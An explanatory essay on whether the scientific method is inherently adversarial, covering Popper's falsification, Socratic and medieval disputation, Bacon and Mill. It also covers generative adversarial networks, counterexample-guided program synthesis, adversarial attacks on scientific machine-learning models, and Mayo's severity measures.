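# Is the Scientific Method Inherently Adversarial? Hypotheses, Tests and Simplicity

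## The question and the terms it turns on

The scientific method is the procedure by which scientists propose explanations of what they observe and check them against further observations. In 1910 the American philosopher John Dewey listed five steps: someone feels a difficulty, defines it, thinks of a possible solution, reasons out what would follow from it, and then observes or experiments until they can accept or reject it. Textbooks still print similar lists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method*, though few philosophers now believe that every science follows one fixed set of steps. The philosopher Peter Caws, whom Woodcock (2014) quotes, looked for what is common to jobs as different as classifying stars and curing diseases. He found little more than the demands to be faithful to the evidence and to keep the formulation simple, with evidence taking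 priority if the two conflict.

Testing an explanation means giving it a chance to fail, and scientists also test one another's explanations. People therefore often describe science as adversarial, a contest in which ideas must survive criticism. Others think this description is badly wrong, because so much scientific work consists of building instruments, collecting data and helping colleagues. The disagreement is partly about science and partly about the words "adversarial" and "inherently", each of which has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

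### The loop

The part of the method in dispute is a loop, which the philosopher Karl Popper described roughly as follows in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). A scientist tentatively puts forward an idea before it has any justification. They deduce predictions from the idea, together with other statements that scientists already accept, and compare them with experimental results. If the predictions hold, the idea has passed for the time being, and nobody has found a reason to discard it. If a prediction fails, that counts against the idea. The scientist can then drop it, change it, or keep it and look for a mistake elsewhere, and the next round begins.

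Popper left out where ideas come from. He thought there was no logical method of having new ones, and handed that question to psychologists.

A standard example of hypothesis testing is the physician Ignaz Semmelweis's nineteenth-century search for the cause of childbed fever. In the philosopher Carl Hempel's retelling, Semmelweis could reject some hypotheses at once because they conflicted with facts he already had. For others, he had to work out what he should observe if the hypothesis were true (its "test implications", in Hempel's term) and then run an experiment to see whether it happened.

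The loop contains two jobs. A proposer offers hypotheses and a tester devises ways to check them. Semmelweis did both.

### The number box

A toy example shows the loop in isolation. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum described an experiment with short computer programs that take a number and return yes or no according to a simple concept, such as "x is odd". He showed eight people a few numbers that a program accepted and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

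The number box is a version of this game in which the player may also choose numbers to try. It takes any whole number from 1 to 100 and shows yes or no according to a fixed rule that the player cannot see. So far it has shown yes for 4, 8 and 16. Four rules fit: the box accepts the multiples of 4, or the even numbers, or the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), or the numbers up to 20. The rules agree about the past and disagree about what will happen next:

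| Number tried | Multiples of 4 | Even numbers | Powers of two | Numbers up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 12 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 32 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 60 | yes | yes | no | no |

Suppose the player favours "powers of two". Under that rule, the answer for 12 should be no, so the player tries 12. If the box shows no, the favoured rule has passed the test and the other three are ruled out. If it shows yes, "powers of two" is ruled out and the other three remain. The player might also patch the rule to "powers of two, and 12 as well", which fits all four answers but would need its own test.

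Each of the four rules is a hypothesis, a statement about how something works that rules out at least some possible observations. "The box shows either yes or no for 12" is not a hypothesis because it rules out nothing. A model represents a phenomenon in a formal or simplified way and can be used to derive predictions. A short program that returns yes for even numbers would be a model of the box, and the claim that the box works the same way would be a hypothesis.

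The answers so far do not single out one of the four rules. Tenenbaum made the same point about one of his own sets of examples, 16, 8, 2 and 64. Those numbers do not logically imply "powers of two", because they also fit "even numbers" and contrived rules such as the powers of two with one or two left out. His subjects still overwhelmingly chose "powers of two".

Ninety-seven numbers in the number box remain untried, and each could fit the rule or not, so 2<sup>97</sup> different sets of numbers (about 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup>) agree with the three answers. Nobody works through that many, so a player starts with a hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses under consideration before testing begins. Tenenbaum's model of his subjects used 5,083 hypotheses: every run of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100, plus a few dozen mathematical properties. The space for the number box has four hypotheses.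 The player then learns by striking out the hypotheses that the answers contradict. If several remain when testing stops, the answers don't determine which is right, so scientists usually prefer the simplest.

### One contrary case

Each of the four rules is a general claim about every number from 1 to 100, so one contrary answer is enough to contradict it. An agreeing answer doesn't prove a rule in the same way. A yes for 32 agrees with "powers of two", but it agrees just as well with "even numbers" and "multiples of 4".

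Popper rested his account of science on this asymmetry. Statements about single cases never add up to a general statement, he argued, but they can contradict one. However many white swans someone has seen, it does not follow that all swans are white, and a single black swan shows that they are not. The reasoning in the negative direction is ordinary deduction, of a form that logicians call modus tollens:

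- If the hypothesis is true, we will observe P.
- We do not observe P.
- So the hypothesis is false.

If the second line is instead "we do observe P", the conclusion "so the hypothesis is true" does not follow, because something else might have led to P.

The box has only a hundred numbers, so a player could prove the rule by trying them all. A law of nature, however, covers unlimited cases, including future ones, so no finite number of agreeing cases can prove it.

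The asymmetry also reverses for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "Unicorns exist." Finding one unicorn would prove the claim, but failing to find one in a particular place would not disprove it, because there could be unicorns somewhere else.

For rules that allow exceptions, neither half of the asymmetry holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares the claim that all but finitely many swans are white with the claim that all but finitely many are black. Any finite collection of swans fits both claims, since swans of the wrong colour could be the exceptions. An inquirer who keeps the first claim until something contradicts it will therefore keep it for ever, even if it is false. A better policy is to switch to the rival claim whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have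 the rival's colour. If one of the two claims is true, this inquirer will eventually settle on it, even though no observation refutes the other.

A contrary case may not show that the hypothesis is false. Suppose the player's hypothesis is "powers of two" and the box shows yes for 12. The rule may be something else, but the player may also have typed 16 by mistake, or the display may be faulty. To predict what the display will show, the player has to assume that the typing and the display are both in order. Background claims like these, which one needs in order to derive a prediction from a hypothesis, are called auxiliary assumptions. Strictly, then, a refutation is a result that contradicts a prediction derived from a hypothesis together with its auxiliary assumptions, and logic alone does not settle which of them is false. Popper admitted that a determined defender can always rescue a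 theory by adjusting something else, but he replied that scientific method should consist partly of refusing to do this.

### What "adversarial" can mean

Philosophers who study arguing have a similar dispute. Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, complains that the concept varies so much that people have not understood the question well. He argues that argument is essentially adversarial, even between people who agree, because beliefs are a burden to hold and we can't simply choose them. Stevens and Cohen (2018), in *The attraction of the ideal has no traction on the real*, focus instead on roles, saying that we naturally become proponents and opponents when we argue but can choose more cooperative roles. One can accept much of both papers, since "adversarial" means something different in each.

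In science the word has at least four uses.

**Aiming to refute.** In this sense, a test is adversarial if the tester chooses it because they think it is likely to refute the hypothesis. A player who suspects that the box accepts all even numbers, and tries 12 to refute "powers of two", is testing adversarially. People can test their own ideas this way, without a second person.

The jobs of proposing a theory and testing it can go to different people. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes how McQueen and Müller, who work in physics and philosophy, did this with each other's theories. In one project McQueen was the advocate and Müller the critic, and in the next they swapped. They recommend that the critic first build the strongest version of the theory, with the advocate supervising, and only then raise objections. They write that neither project aimed at a victory for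 one side.

Two parties are adversaries in the sense of having **opposed interests** if one does worse when the other does better. Two laboratories that have staked their reputations on different rules for the box might test each other's rule very hard. They might also conceal answers that don't suit them, which is adversarial too but makes it harder to find out the rule. In an adversarial collaboration, holders of rival theories try to get the hard testing without the concealment by designing a study together and agreeing beforehand what would count against each theory.

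**Searching for the worst case.** The aim here is to find a method of inquiry that works whatever the world is like. A player who plans to try 32 and 64 will do well if the rule is "numbers up to 20", because the first no settles it. Under any of the other three rules, both answers will be yes and the player won't know which of the three is correct. Trying 6 and 60 is safer because each of the four rules gives a different pair of answers. The plan would succeed even if a malicious designer knew it and picked the rule accordingly, though no such designer has to exist. This guarantee holds only if the real rule is in the hypothesis space. If it were "multiples of 4 except 60", both answers would be no and the player would wrongly conclude that the rule was "powers of two".

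In practice, one of these uses can apply without the others. Someone working alone can try to refute their own hypothesis, with no division of labour and no rival. A friendly colleague can check a result without expecting it to fail.

### What "inherent" can mean

Calling science inherently adversarial might mean that adversarial testing is part of what science is, so an inquiry without it would not be science. Popper comes closest to this view, but he offered his criterion, that experience must be able to refute a scientific system, as a proposal for a convention. He criticised the positivists, who held that only verifiable statements have meaning, for trying to find the border between science and metaphysics in the nature of things. He freely admitted that value judgements had guided his proposal, and someone with other aims for science could reject it without making a factual mistake.

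A more modest claim is that adversarial testing is the best way to do science. A player who never tries to refute a favourite rule would then still be inquiring, and the question is whether that player takes longer to find the right rule or misses it more often. Experiments and calculations can help answer that question, which they couldn't do if it were a matter of convention.

Finally, the adversarial element might belong to the scientific community rather than to each scientist. Popper held a version of this view too. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* quoted in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he wrote that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and cannot come from individuals trying to be objective. Even if a scientist is fully convinced that a theory is unassailable, colleagues will take this as a challenge.

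The philosopher Marcello Pera pictured science as a conversation between an investigator, Nature and a sceptical community. *Risk Agoras* (2013) builds on this picture in its model of scientific debate and adds two rules of conduct. Anyone may contest any explanation, and the community must treat every explanation it adopts as open to defeat. A community could follow both rules even if every member were stubbornly attached to their own theory.

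### Who says yes to what

Popper holds that aiming to refute hypotheses is part of what science is, by convention, and also a feature of the scientific community. Those who see a test as a way to learn from any result would reject the first claim. They include many Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as each result comes in. They can still accept that trying to refute a hypothesis is sometimes the most informative thing to do.

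Philosophers who stress exploration and cooperation give a broader "no" to the question of whether the scientific method is inherently adversarial. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes Thomas Kuhn's "normal science" as including some testing of hypotheses but leaving the field's central presuppositions unquestioned. Others point to exploratory experiments, which scientists run to find regularities, often before they have a hypothesis to refute. Most of these philosophers accept a community in which anyone may object.

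The worst-case sense has supporters in formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods of inquiry reach the truth. They judge a method by whether it eventually reaches the right answer whatever is observed, which is a claim about how best to inquire. Opposed interests also come up mostly in a practical question, whether theories are tested better when rivals do the testing.

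## How old adversarial testing is

Popper's account of refutation dates from the twentieth century, but people were methodically refuting one another more than two thousand years earlier. At first they attacked claims and books. Later they also used experiments that could count against an explanation of nature, and in recent decades they have used computer programs to carry out some of the attacks.

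### Attacking claims and books

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates (469–399 BC) questions people with a reputation for wisdom. His method is the elenchus, a Greek word that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". Someone states a thesis they claim to know. Socrates gets them to agree to other statements and then shows that these conflict with the thesis.

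He did this to Meletus, one of his accusers, at his trial. Meletus said that Socrates believed in no gods at all, but had also charged him with believing in strange new spiritual things. When Socrates questioned him, Meletus agreed that nobody could believe in the doings of spirits without believing in spirits, and that spirits were either gods or the children of gods. His own answers therefore implied that Socrates did believe in gods.

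The elenchus is adversarial in that it aims to refute, and it has the same weakness as refutation in science. Socrates showed that Meletus's statements could not all be true, but not which one was false. Meletus could have kept his accusation and taken back his statements about spirits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* points out that the premises have no authority beyond the partner's agreement, and that scholars disagree about what the method can establish. Hugh Benson thinks it may only convict the partner of confusion. Gregory Vlastos argued that it supports Socrates' own ethical views, because he had tested them well and not refuted them. Socrates also seems to have used the method on his own views.

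The most famous advice of this kind today comes from a critique of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy by the mathematician Ibn al-Haytham (965 to about 1040), who came from Basra and worked in Cairo. In the historian Abdelhamid Sabra's translation, in Harvard Magazine's *Ibn al-Haytham*, someone who investigates the writings of scientists has a duty to "make himself an enemy of all that he reads" and attack it from every side. The investigator should also suspect himself, to avoid both prejudice and leniency.

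Here the reader acts as the opponent of a text. According to the historian Y. Tzvi Langermann, in *Ibn al-Haytham*, the critique shows in great detail where Ptolemy broke the principles of natural philosophy. One principle was that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles about a fixed centre. Ptolemy's "equant" violated it by making a planet's motion uniform about a point away from the centre of its circle. Ibn al-Haytham found this conflict without new observations, much as Socrates had found one in what Meletus said. The conflict was real, but we now know that the principle was wrong. Planets speed up and slow down, and the equant approximated this rather well.

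His experiments are mostly in a different book, the *Optics*, alongside geometrical proofs. He also followed his own advice to suspect himself. As a young man he endorsed Ptolemy's claim that the Moon looks larger near the horizon because vapours in the air refract its light, and he even supplied a "proof". In the *Optics* he instead explained the effect mainly by the psychology of perception, which is correct.

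Muslim Heritage calls Ibn al-Haytham the father of the modern scientific method and says there is "no doubt" that he preceded Francis Bacon and René Descartes. The *Optics* is good evidence that he was an important early experimenter. However, the passage people usually quote is about how to read and doesn't mention experiments. Europeans also knew him for the *Optics*, not for his critique of Ptolemy. The title doesn't suit Bacon much better, since Socrates was seeking refutations and Ibn al-Haytham was running experiments long before Bacon.

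Medieval European universities made opponent an official role. According to *The Medieval Culture of Disputation* (Penn Press), disputation, a formal debate with strict rules, became their preferred method of teaching. The pattern goes back to Aristotle, who described an opponent trying to get a respondent to accept propositions that together contradict the respondent's thesis.

Logicians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries developed a form of disputation called the *obligatio*, in which the respondent often had to uphold a statement that both parties knew was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives an example. The opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the respondent accepts this for the sake of the exercise. The opponent then says that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line, the southern border of Pennsylvania.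 The respondent has to concede this because it is true and what has been accepted so far neither implies nor contradicts it. The respondent must then also concede that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line, because it follows. The respondent would have had to deny both statements about the line if the opponent had put them in the reverse order.

The opponent tried to trap the respondent in a contradiction, which taught neither of them whether the claim under debate was true. Another format, the *quaestio*, addressed real questions on which people disagreed. In both, the university could assign someone to object whether or not they believed the objection, and modern thesis defences seem to descend from this practice. The philosopher John Locke thought that disputation only kept the "ingenious and idle" busy with unintelligible terms. The Wilson Quarterly (2012), reporting the historian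 Alex Novikoff's research, suggests that Locke owed the practice more than he admitted.

### Attacking explanations of nature

Bacon's *Novum Organum* (1620) applied the search for contrary cases to general claims about nature, and explained why people neglect it. Bacon told the story of Diagoras the atheist, who was shown a temple's pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned. Bacon thought that agreeing cases sway people more than contrary ones do, although contrary cases are stronger evidence about whether a general claim is true. Donaldson, who translates the passage in the James Lind Library's *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations*, thinks it anticipates Popper but makes a weaker claim. Bacon ranked negative evidence above positive evidence but did not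 make refutability the mark of a scientific statement.

Bacon also noticed that when people meet a contrary instance, they save the general claim from refutation with "some frivolous distinction", although amending the claim would be truer.

Bacon also had a procedure for choosing between rival explanations. The second book of *The New Organon* describes "crucial instances", named after the signposts at a fork in the road. In one example, heavy bodies might fall because of their own nature or because the mass of the Earth attracts them. If the Earth attracts them, the attraction should depend on how far away they are. Bacon proposed taking two clocks, one driven by falling weights and one by a spring, and adjusting them to run at the same rate. Someone should then carry the weight-driven clock up a very high steeple, and later down a mine. If it ran slower in the steeple and faster in the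 mine, the Earth's attraction would be the cause of weight.

This is adversarial testing without a human opponent, because the two explanations predict different things and the result will count against one of them. But a hundred metres up, gravity is weaker by about three parts in 100,000, which could change the clock's rate by less than three seconds a day, and clocks in 1620 could be out by a quarter of an hour a day. Bacon would probably have seen no difference he could trust, and might have rejected the better explanation because of an auxiliary assumption that his clocks were accurate enough.

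John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He distinguished presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, from assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. His scientific example was Newton's physics, whose account of gravity Einstein improved on in 1915. Mill said people could trust Newton's physics as much as they did only because they were free to question it.

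Mill also said that if an important truth has no opponents, we need to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments we can. His example was the Catholic Church, which heard a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint. He regretted that education had lost both Socratic questioning and the medieval disputation, though he thought disputation was inferior because its premises came from authority. He admitted that pointing out errors would be a poor end in itself, but valued it highly as a means to positive knowledge.

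This is the sense of "adversarial" that applies to communities, and Mill mostly had religion, morals and politics in mind. He also thought that conflicting opinions commonly each contain part of the truth, so a contest with one winner would lose some of it.

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), ran into the same problem in science. He worried mainly that scientists come to love their own explanations as parents love a child. They then look for facts that suit the explanation, overlook the others, and force the facts and the theory to fit each other. As a remedy, he proposed that a scientist should think of every reasonable explanation at the outset and be a parent to all of them, expecting some to fail. The conflicts between the hypotheses sharpen each of them and suggest tests that scientists would otherwise miss.

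More than one hypothesis may also survive testing. Geologists disagreed about whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging of the Earth's crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. Chamberlin thought that all three had contributed, and that the problem was to work out how much each had done. Eliminating hypotheses until one remains would give the wrong answer here, unless combinations are included among the hypotheses. Chamberlin also acknowledged drawbacks to his method. He said that students prefer a single explanation, such as glaciers scooping out the lakes, and that people who get used to following several lines of thought at once tend to become quiet, because they can only say one thing at a time.

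Chamberlin's method is meant to counter a scientist's affection for their own hypothesis, so one person can apply it. *Science* reprinted the lecture in 1965 after John Platt quoted a later version of it in "Strong inference", an essay about eliminating rival hypotheses.

### Programs that look for failures

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network. It contains two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The generator makes up examples, such as images of handwritten digits, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. The researchers compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

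Training repeats the following steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers, z, into made-up examples, G(z).
2. The discriminator receives these and some real examples, x, and outputs a probability for each, D(G(z)) or D(x).
3. The training procedure adjusts the discriminator slightly, so that its probabilities become higher for real examples and lower for made-up ones.
4. With new random numbers, the procedure adjusts the generator slightly in the direction that makes the discriminator do worse.

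Both adjustments refer to one quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real examples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over made-up examples

The discriminator is trained to increase V and the generator to decrease it. The goal is to find the generator that minimizes the highest V any discriminator could reach. This minimax objective evaluates the generator against its worst case, the best possible discriminator.

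For a fixed generator, it is possible to work out what that discriminator does. If p<sub>data</sub>(x) is how often x occurs in the real data and p<sub>g</sub>(x) is how often the generator produces it, the best answer is

D*(x) = p<sub>data</sub>(x) / (p<sub>data</sub>(x) + p<sub>g</sub>(x))

Suppose the real data are tosses of a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the generator produces heads 50% of the time. The best discriminator then gives heads a probability of 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, of being real, and tails 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. With natural logarithms, V is about −1.28. V falls as the generator's share of heads rises toward 80%. At 80%, the discriminator can do no better than answer 1/2 every time, and V is −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is always the minimum and that the generator reaches it only by matching the real data exactly.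 At that point neither side can improve, so the game is in equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that the discriminator reaches its best answer at every step. Real training adjusts the numbers inside two networks of limited size. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the theoretical results depend on convexity (roughly, having no false minimum where training can get stuck) and don't apply to networks in practice. Training can go wrong when the generator gets too far ahead of the discriminator and produces the same few outputs over and over.

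Counterexample-guided synthesis can give a real guarantee, because it works on a different kind of problem. Program synthesis means having a computer write a program that meets a specification, a statement of what must hold for every possible input. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, dates the main ideas to a paper that he and four colleagues published in 2006, and the name to 2008. The method goes like this:

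1. A synthesizer finds a program that meets the specification on a small set of inputs, which at the start may be a single random one.
2. A checker searches for an input on which this program fails.
3. If the checker finds one, it joins the set, and the synthesizer has to find a program that works on everything in the set.
4. The loop stops when the checker finds no counterexample. It also stops when the synthesizer has no candidate left, as lecture notes from the University of Washington add, and then the space of programs contains no solution.

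Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers x and y, and the candidates are "x", "y", "x + y" and "x if x is greater than y, otherwise y". The first input is x = 3, y = 1, and the synthesizer proposes "x". The checker finds that this fails for x = 1, y = 2. Only the last candidate gets both inputs right, and it is correct for every other input too, so two inputs were enough to find it. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020), on finding functions that prove a system stable, gives an equally short example in which the learner proposes g(x) = x, the verifier finds a counterexample, and the learner then proposes x², for which the verifier finds none.

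The checker in such a system reasons about all inputs at once, so if the checking method is sound, finding no counterexample proves that the program meets its specification. The loop is fast when each counterexample rules out many programs besides the one that failed. Solar-Lezama gives a slow example, in which the synthesizer has to find a constant c such that x never equals y + c. No such constant exists, but each counterexample rules out just one value of c. With 32-bit numbers, the loop could run for more than four billion rounds before ending. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, note that the loop always ends if there are finitely many candidate programs, but may not if there are infinitely many.

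A scientist has nothing like this checker, because experiments give results only for the cases tried. With the number box, such a checker would let a player submit "powers of two" and get back either a number for which the rule was wrong or a certificate that there was none. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) points to an earlier version of the arrangement, in which the computer scientist Dana Angluin had a learner put questions to a teacher.

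The guarantee also covers only what the specification states. Suppose someone wants a program to sort lists but specifies only that the output must be in order. Solar-Lezama points out that for the list 3, 2, 4, 2, 1, the output 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 would then be acceptable. If the specification adds that every output number must occur in the input, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 would still be acceptable.

### Does a successful attack refute a scientific model?

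People also search for failures in finished machine-learning models. In an adversarial attack, someone finds a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. In a 2022 blog post, *epistemology and adversarial attacks*, the astrophysicist David Hogg observed that industry treats successful attacks as a strange feature of the technology. He thinks that in many natural-science contexts an attack "completely invalidates" the method, because it shows that the model isn't doing what scientists expect.

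Machine-learning researchers judge a model by how well it predicts held-out data, which was not used to train it. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, argue that a scientific theory has to do much more, such as explain data in several domains and connect with other well-confirmed theories. The discovery that the universe is expanding mattered because of what it revealed about the universe's age and history. They doubt that anyone would have thought it important if Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason had instead announced a neural network that predicted the redshifts of held-out galaxies.

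Suppose that a network sorts images of galaxies into spirals and ellipticals, and that changing a few pixels by less than the camera's noise turns a spiral into an elliptical. The argument is then:

- If the network were judging by the shape of the galaxy alone, this change would not affect its answer.
- The change does affect its answer.
- So the network is not judging by shape alone.

This is modus tollens again, and it refutes a claim about how the network reaches its answers. One contrived image does not contradict the claim that the network gets 95% of this telescope's images right, because that claim allows exceptions and the telescope's images aren't chosen to fool the network.

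But astronomers usually want more than that. They may want to use the network on fainter galaxies or with another telescope, where they have no correct answers to check it against. They would trust it there because they believed it used the right features, and the attack has undermined that reason. Hogg's argument seems right for such cases, and whenever scientists take the network as an explanation.

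It has much less force when the network only has to suggest things. Hogg and Villar accept using machine learning to propose objects or materials for follow-up, since experiments will check the proposals. An attack on such a network shows that some of its proposals are bad, which the scientific method has always allowed for. Hogg and Villar also accept machine learning for modelling nuisances such as instrument quirks.

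Some philosophers would go further. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, think that successful "naked prediction", meaning prediction without a description of what is going on, challenges traditional ideas of scientific method, although they still see inherent value in such descriptions. If science needed only prediction, an attack would matter only to the extent that it exposed bad predictions on data that scientists actually meet, and "completely invalidates" would be too strong. Attacks can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a scientific model is for.

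When an attack succeeds, practitioners often add attacked examples to the training data and train again. Hogg and Villar remark that this leaves performance on data as the standard of truth. If the network only learns to handle attacks already found, retraining could amount to one of Bacon's frivolous distinctions. It could also change how the network judges images in general. Testing the network with a new kind of attack would help show which has happened.

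### What is new

People have long searched for contrary cases and appointed someone to raise objections. By 1620, Bacon had combined the search for contrary cases with experiments. Formal games between an opponent and a respondent are older still. Around 1302, the logician Walter Burley wrote down rules for one such game, the *obligatio*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under these rules a respondent never has to concede an inconsistent set of statements, whatever the opponent proposes, which is a worst-case guarantee. Roger Swyneshed's rival rules from the 1330s simplified the respondent's task but lost this guarantee. A respondent could have to concede "you are in Rome or you are running", "you are not in Rome" and "you are not running", one after the other.

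Burley's rules kept the respondent consistent but did not make the statements true. The recent methods have a target outside the game, either a body of data or a specification, and their inventors could prove how the game relates to that target. The proof for generative adversarial networks covers an idealised version of the game, while the proof for counterexample-guided synthesis shows that the resulting program is correct on every input, provided that the checker is sound and the specification matches what its author intended.

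The automatic search is the most clearly new part. Socrates, a university opponent or a rival scientist could raise only the objections that occurred to them, while a program can try cases that nobody would think of. But a search gives no guarantee unless it covers every case. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, explains this with an imaginary AI system that gives cooking instructions. A tester asks it how to take fries out of a fryer and a cake out of an oven. If the tester first says that the kitchen has no utensils, the system may answer one question dangerously. If there are no gloves either, it may answer both dangerously. Someone could always come up with a more dangerous scenario, so the worst result so far is only a lower bound on the risk.

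Gal also recommends that the person who designs such a test should not be the one who tries to break the system, because someone who does both has a reason to do one of them badly. The designer wants to close loopholes, which lowers the measured risk, while the attacker wants to find them, which raises it.

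## The view that a test is an attempt to refute

The strongest argument that science is inherently adversarial starts from how easy it is to find evidence that agrees with a theory. In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

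Popper complained that Adler's theory could explain anything. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save one. According to Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, and each needs to prove that he dares to do something. A theory that would have fitted either man's behaviour gains no support from fitting one of them. But Einstein's theory of gravity implied that stars seen near the Sun should appear shifted slightly away from it, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that they were not.

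Popper concluded that agreement with a prediction should count in a theory's favor only if the prediction was risky, and that "every genuine test of a theory is an attempt to falsify it". If that is right, someone who only collects cases that agree with a theory isn't testing it at all, and so isn't doing science.

### Conjectures and survivors

Popper thought that no number of observations could make a general law even probable, so anyone who demanded a justification for a hypothesis before testing it would have to throw out the laws of physics. He thought a hypothesis should be judged by how it fares in tests. Popper wrote in 1959 that we should try "as hard as we can to overthrow our solution, rather than defend it". He admitted that few people do this, but thought that others would usually criticize their solutions for them.

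Popper called a hypothesis "corroborated" if it has stood up to severe tests so far. Corroboration doesn't come from counting agreeing cases. People have seen a great many black crows, but Popper judged "all crows are black" to be less well corroborated than the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, because an exact number has far more ways of turning out wrong.

Corroboration is also not a probability. In the number box, "powers of two" implies "the box shows no for 60". The claim about 60 is at least as probable as the rule, whatever the evidence, because it is true whenever the rule is. It also says almost nothing. Someone who wanted only probable claims would do best with "the box shows yes or no for 60", which is certain. Scientists want claims that say a lot, and Popper inferred that high probability can't be what they are after. (He thought the same reasoning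 explains why they like simple hypotheses.)

This shows that scientists want something besides probability, but not that they can do without probability. An engineer choosing between two equally detailed formulas for the strength of a bridge wants the one more likely to be right tomorrow, and a report on past tests doesn't by itself give a reason to expect one to do better than the other.

### Measuring severity

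Popper also proposed a formula for how severe a test is. Let h be the hypothesis, e the result it predicts, and b the background knowledge that everyone takes for granted during the test. Then

severity = p(e, given h and b) / p(e, given b alone)

A test is severe if the hypothesis makes likely a result that we would otherwise not expect. Suppose that, according to b, the number box follows one of the four rules and all four are equally probable. The player favours "powers of two", tries 12, and the box shows no. That rule makes a no certain, but the other three would give a yes, so the severity is 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4. If the player tries 32 and gets a yes, three of the four rules would have given the same answer, so the severity is 1 ÷ 3/4, or about 1.3.

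One problem with the formula is that it counts evidence as support too easily. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, combines Einstein's theory with the claim that the radioactivity of the water at Fukushima is within acceptable levels. The combination still implies that starlight bends near the Sun, so Popper's ratio is the same for it as for Einstein's theory alone. The eclipse photographs therefore seem to support the claim about the water.

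Popper wanted a measure of corroboration that fell when someone tacked an idle claim onto a hypothesis, and he added a term to his definitions to make this happen. But by his own account the term makes no difference if the hypothesis is a universal law with a probability of zero, and he thought universal laws do have a probability of zero in a large enough universe. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that his measure can't be applied at all in that case.

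He also admitted that no formula could fully capture a sincere attempt at refutation, which is the most clearly adversarial part of his account. He said his measure should count as corroboration only if the evidence came from such attempts.

### Mayo's severity

Mayo thinks that Popper was right to require severity but never managed to say what it was. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she makes it depend on what the testing procedure could have found. If the procedure had little chance of exposing a false claim, passing it is poor evidence for the claim. The Bactra Review's review of her earlier book, *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, formally defines the severity with which a hypothesis passes as the probability that the test would have produced a worse fit than it did if the hypothesis were false.

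*First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) gives the example of a plant whose cooling water should average no more than 150 degrees. Inspectors take 100 readings. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The average is 152, two standard errors over the limit. If the true average were exactly 150, the inspectors would have got an average below 152 about 98% of the time. So the claim "the true average exceeds the limit" passes with severity 0.98.

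The same data support stronger claims less well. To find the severity of "the true excess is more than m degrees", take (2 − m)/1, the distance from m to the observed excess in standard errors. Then look up how often a normally distributed quantity falls below that point:

| Claim about the true excess | Distance in standard errors | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| more than 0 degrees | 2 | 0.98 |
| more than 1 degree | 1 | 0.84 |
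| more than 2 degrees | 0 | 0.50 |
| more than 3 degrees | −1 | 0.16 |

The best single estimate of the excess is 2 degrees, but there is no good evidence that it is more than 2, because the inspectors would get a figure at least this high half the time if the true excess were exactly 2.

These numbers measure "how well probed" a hypothesis is, as Mayo puts it in *Two Severities?* (2014), not the probability that it is true. They also depend on how the inspectors got the data. Suppose they had taken 20 separate sets of 100 readings and reported only the hottest. Even with the water at exactly 150 degrees, at least one of the 20 sets would average 152 or more about 37% of the time. The severity of "the water is too hot" would then be 0.63 instead of 0.98, although the reported figures would look the same.

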